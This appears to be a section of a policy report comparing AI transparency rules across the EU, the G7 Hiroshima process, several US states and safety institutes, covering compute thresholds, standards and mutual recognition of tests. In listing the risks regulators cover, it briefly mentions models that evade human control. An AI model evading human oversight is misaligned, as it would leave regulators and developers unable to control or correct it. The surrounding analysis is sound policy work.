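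PAI's argument about the Friends Group's reach has also only partly held up. In January 2026 Bogen and colleagues found that organisations from 13 of the group's countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, were not eligible to file a report, even though their governments had endorsed the process and reporting is its main activity.

The EU did better on Recommendation 2B, at least on participation. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders helped develop the code, including PAI, which contributed to all four working groups. PAI wrote in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) that the final text reflected most of its recommendations. This is PAI's own assessment, and it doesn't show that any particular field in the Form came from PAI. The drafting process opened in September 2024, a month before *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* came out, so the report can't explain why the EU invited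 so many people.

Interoperability did not become a key objective of the EU code, whose stated aims are to help developers comply with the Act and to let the AI Office assess whether they have. The transparency chapter doesn't mention the Hiroshima code, and the Form follows the Act's annexes so closely that its drafters had little need for another source. They may still have consulted the Hiroshima code, since the EU takes part in the G7 process, but the chapter contains no evidence that it shaped the Form. PAI wrote that the Form had "the potential to promote policy interoperability" and urged the drafters to consider harmonising future versions with international practice, which suggests that it saw the alignment as incomplete.

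The limited influence between the two codes seems to run from the EU to the G7 process. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, observed that companies in the first round of Hiroshima reports often cited EU legislation as a guide to their own governance. Version 2.0 also lists the EU code among the standards a company can say it uses. PAI had suggested that the Hiroshima code might one day count as an EU code, which would have spared developers a second set of documents. Companies that tick the box for the EU code still have to answer the rest of the questionnaire, so it saves them very little work.

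## Common thresholds, technical standards and safety institutes

Howell and Ifayemi did not expect the EU and the G7 to make documents comparable on their own. In their remaining recommendations, they ask governments to agree on which models need extra scrutiny, standards bodies to decide what a document should contain, and public testing institutes to cooperate closely enough to rely on each other's results.

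### Where the line falls

In Recommendation 1, Howell and Ifayemi urged national governments and the EU to cooperate on thresholds and to support the OECD's work on them. If two governments cover the same models for the same reasons, they will probably want similar tests and precautions. Developers would then record similar results, which readers could compare.

In October 2024 the two binding frameworks set different compute thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, used 10²⁶ FLOPs for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because a fairly small model of that kind could help someone design a pathogen.

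Developers usually estimate training computation by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training software performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

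6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

That is more than three times the EU's threshold and about a third of the American one. A model with the same number of parameters would cross the EU threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and the American one after about 42 trillion. Under the 2024 texts, the developer would have had to give the EU its evaluation results and reports of serious incidents, but the American computation threshold would not have required it to report to the Department of Commerce.

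The two definitions covered different dangers, so a shared threshold would not have been enough. The Act's "systemic risk" includes effects on health, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The American order covered serious risks to security, the economy and public health, and its examples were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that evade human control. A developer could test for everything on the American list without checking whether its model discriminates against job applicants. Howell and Ifayemi also warned that officials would revise each threshold based on its own definition, which could make the thresholds diverge further.

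### Computation as a stand-in for risk

Computation appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts and express it as one number, but it is only loosely connected with danger. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques, identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, that can give a developer frontier capabilities below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model the developer already has, and letting a model do more computation each time it answers a question. The thresholds count only training computation, so they do not cover the last technique.

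Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in 20 months, as much as the difference between the EU and American thresholds. The paper adds that regulators rely on developers' figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

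Defenders of thresholds reply that computation can be one measure among several. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models advised against using computation alone but saw a role for it as a first filter. *Beyond Training* similarly calls thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that does not govern what happens after training.

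This reply works only where regulators can act on the other measures. The European Commission can use criteria in an annex to the Act to designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOPs as posing systemic risk. California has no equivalent power. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that legislators there considered a more limited procedure for smaller developers but dropped it.

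### The thresholds in late 2026

The US compute threshold is still used in state law, although the executive order that introduced it has been revoked. California adopted the threshold in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York followed with its RAISE Act. Illinois has since passed a third law.

| Law | Which models or developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
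| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Models above 10²⁵ FLOPs, or designated by the Commission | In force |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The same computation and revenue lines as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Scope very similar to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; safety-framework and audit duties start in 2028 |

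New York deliberately brought its AI law closer to California's. Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the version she signed in March 2026 closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois went further by becoming the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

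Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and treats them as a national standard in practice. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's law as another separate state standard, because developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. Both descriptions are fair, since the states agree on which companies to regulate but set different reporting deadlines.

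The EU and the United States still have different compute thresholds. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOPs and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. All of them fall under the EU's strictest duties, but only the first three exceed California's threshold. These compute figures are outside estimates, since developers seldom publish their own.

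Even a model above both thresholds would come with different documents. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a public transparency report for each new model, giving its languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and include the results. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If the model behind the Lisbon pharmacy chatbot fell under SB 53, its report would have to list Portuguese as a supported language but could leave out the garbled drug doses.

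SB 53 does allow some reuse, because a developer can put the required information in its existing model card instead of writing a separate report. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider thresholds in international standards but align with a federal definition where this suits the law's purposes, so California has a stronger duty to match federal definitions than EU ones.

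The federal government has yet to settle on a definition. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) described the federal government as still grappling with many of the questions that California has begun to answer.

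The OECD has collected expert opinion on thresholds but, judging by its published results, has not reached an agreed position. In the *Survey on Thresholds for Advanced AI Systems*, published in 2025, 166 experts rated their agreement with 98 statements, and a public consultation ran alongside. According to the paper's summary, it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. The OECD and the UK's institute also held a session on thresholds around the Paris summit of February 2025. According to the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, 27 countries had already agreed on the aim of identifying thresholds. Three American states have made more progress toward common thresholds by copying one another.

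### How a standard could settle the contents

A threshold only determines who has to write a document. For the document's contents, Howell and Ifayemi turned to technical standards, which are common ways of doing something that experts have agreed on. Recommendation 3B asked standards bodies to prioritize common documents for foundation models, and Recommendation 4 asked international research projects to supply the science. The people they consulted thought a standard for describing training data would help most. If every datasheet had to give the number of tokens by language and subject, the researcher comparing two models' Portuguese medical text could read off both figures.

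Companies can ignore a technical standard until something gives it legal weight, such as a law that incorporates it or a court that uses it to judge whether a company behaved reasonably. In the EU's more formal route, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write "harmonised standards" for the AI Act, and authorities presume that a company following them complies with the parts of the Act they cover. SB 53 creates a weaker incentive by requiring large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks.

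Howell and Ifayemi saw several obstacles. The science is limited, and a standard can't usefully require a test score if experts disagree about what the test measures. International standards also take a long time to write, though they thought this mattered less for standards about management processes, which need revising less often. But a process standard would share a weakness of the Hiroshima questionnaire, because two companies could both certify that they have a procedure for checking training data without publishing any information that could be compared.

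Standards bodies also generally charge membership fees and keep drafts and finished texts behind paywalls, and taking part requires time and technical expertise that few civil society groups can spare. Recommendation 3A therefore asked governments, companies and standards bodies to pay for wider participation, including from the Global South. Funding would not resolve Howell and Ifayemi's doubt that a technical committee should decide how much bias is acceptable in a model, which they thought was probably a question for democratic institutions.

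European standards may also differ from international ones, because they must follow the Act's definition of risk and its treatment of fundamental rights. A developer could then follow an international standard in full and still not be presumed to comply with EU law. In 2024 Howell and Ifayemi were unsure whether this would affect documentation for foundation models, and expected harmonised standards for such models to take some time.

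NIST has since begun work on a documentation standard and prepared a "zero draft", an early text for others to comment on, about what developers should record on systems and data. PAI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) describes a session that PAI arranged in early 2026 between NIST and PAI's Enterprise Steering Committee. Its most useful idea is NIST's concept of "profiles". Everyone would use one template with shared fields and definitions, and each sector would specify how the fields apply to it. A shared field might cover test results by language, and a healthcare profile might specify that these include drug doses, so the Lisbon company would get its warning without having to ask.

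Profiles would make documents easiest to compare within a sector. Readers could use only the shared fields to compare documents across sectors, so these comparisons would depend heavily on how many such fields NIST included. PAI also called for plain-language examples and trials at companies outside the technology industry. PAI doesn't report whether NIST accepted this advice. An American draft would still need support from international bodies to become the common format PAI wanted in 2024.

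### What developers publish after release

A model card written at launch can't record what people later do with the model. PAI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, which builds partly on the 2024 report, addresses this gap. It draws on input from more than 30 stakeholders, collects over 70 examples of how organisations gather and document information about their models' effects, and groups this work into four practices.

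Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) then measured 13 developers' progress on those practices. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, who had helped with the 2024 report as PAI staff, wrote the 2026 report. They reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, and rated the leading companies separately from the others.

| Practice | Leaders' progress, 2025–2026 | Progress by the rest |
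|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about usage | Significant | Limited or moderate (PAI's summary gives both) |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

Pratt and Tanjaya found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but nobody outside the companies can tell how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers also report environmental effects in different ways, and PAI calls standards for this reporting "crucial". Howell and Ifayemi had predicted this kind of inconsistency, but they expected governments to cause it by imposing incompatible methods, whereas here it comes from companies choosing their own.

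PAI's ratings cover progress on one kind of disclosure, so they are compatible with the more negative finding in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that the transparency of foundation models declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

Partnership on AI also warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly have developers share information privately instead of publishing it. California's SB 53 partly fits this pattern. Developers' incident reports to the state are exempt from the public records law, and the public will get only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Governments could therefore agree on identical incident forms without giving outside researchers any more information.

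### Safety institutes and mutual recognition

Even if governments can't agree on rules, their safety institutes might accept each other's test results, known as mutual recognition. A developer would then prepare one set of materials, and two governments with different laws could read the same test report.

Howell and Ifayemi called this an "interesting possibility" and listed three conditions for it. Institutes need enough access to models, the resources and powers to test them properly, and agreement on which tests to run, or at least trust in each other's ability to choose them. They recommended that governments create and fund such institutes (Recommendation 5B) and support and enlarge the institutes' network (5C). They also recommended continued international research, with better tracking of what governments had promised (5A).

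The UK AI Safety Institute has since become the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

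The network has not grown as PAI hoped. It still has the ten members it launched with: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy had joined the May 2024 announcement of the planned network but were not among the founders. Kenya is the only African member, and no members are from Latin America.

Access to models has improved in the United States but still depends on developers' consent. By mid-2026 CAISI had agreements to test models before release with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to CSIS. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers to obtain documents and evaluate models. Governments can also block access, as the US government did on 12 June 2026 with an export-control directive that barred non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A foreign institute shut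 out by such an order would have more need of CAISI's results but could not check them.

The network has made more progress on agreed tests. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first best-practice guidance, completed around a machine-learning conference in Seoul in 2026. The guidance explains how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities, keep records, and make results comparable by paying attention to settings and scoring rules.

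Small differences in scoring can change a result substantially. Suppose two institutes test the same model on the same questions about medicines, and the model has an 80% chance of giving the right dose on each try. An institute that allows one try would report about 80%. One that allows three tries and accepts any correct answer would report about 99%, if the tries are independent. A government that saw only the second score might think the model safe for pharmacies.

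AISI mentions no arrangement under which one institute formally accepts another's results. The network has so far worked on shared methods, which mutual recognition would require. Recognition would have little legal effect at present, because developers in Britain and the United States don't need an institute's approval to release a model.

Outside evaluators may become more important because the EU Code of Practice calls for developers of the most capable models to use them, with exceptions, and Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. The network wrote its guidance for outside evaluators like these. If they follow it, an audit done for Illinois could also serve as evidence in the EU, though regulators would still have to agree to accept it.

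SB 53 allows a limited version of that kind of acceptance for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that follows those rules counts as complying with California's, even if it doesn't report to the state. The provision covers only federal rules, so reporting the same incident to the EU's AI Office would not count.
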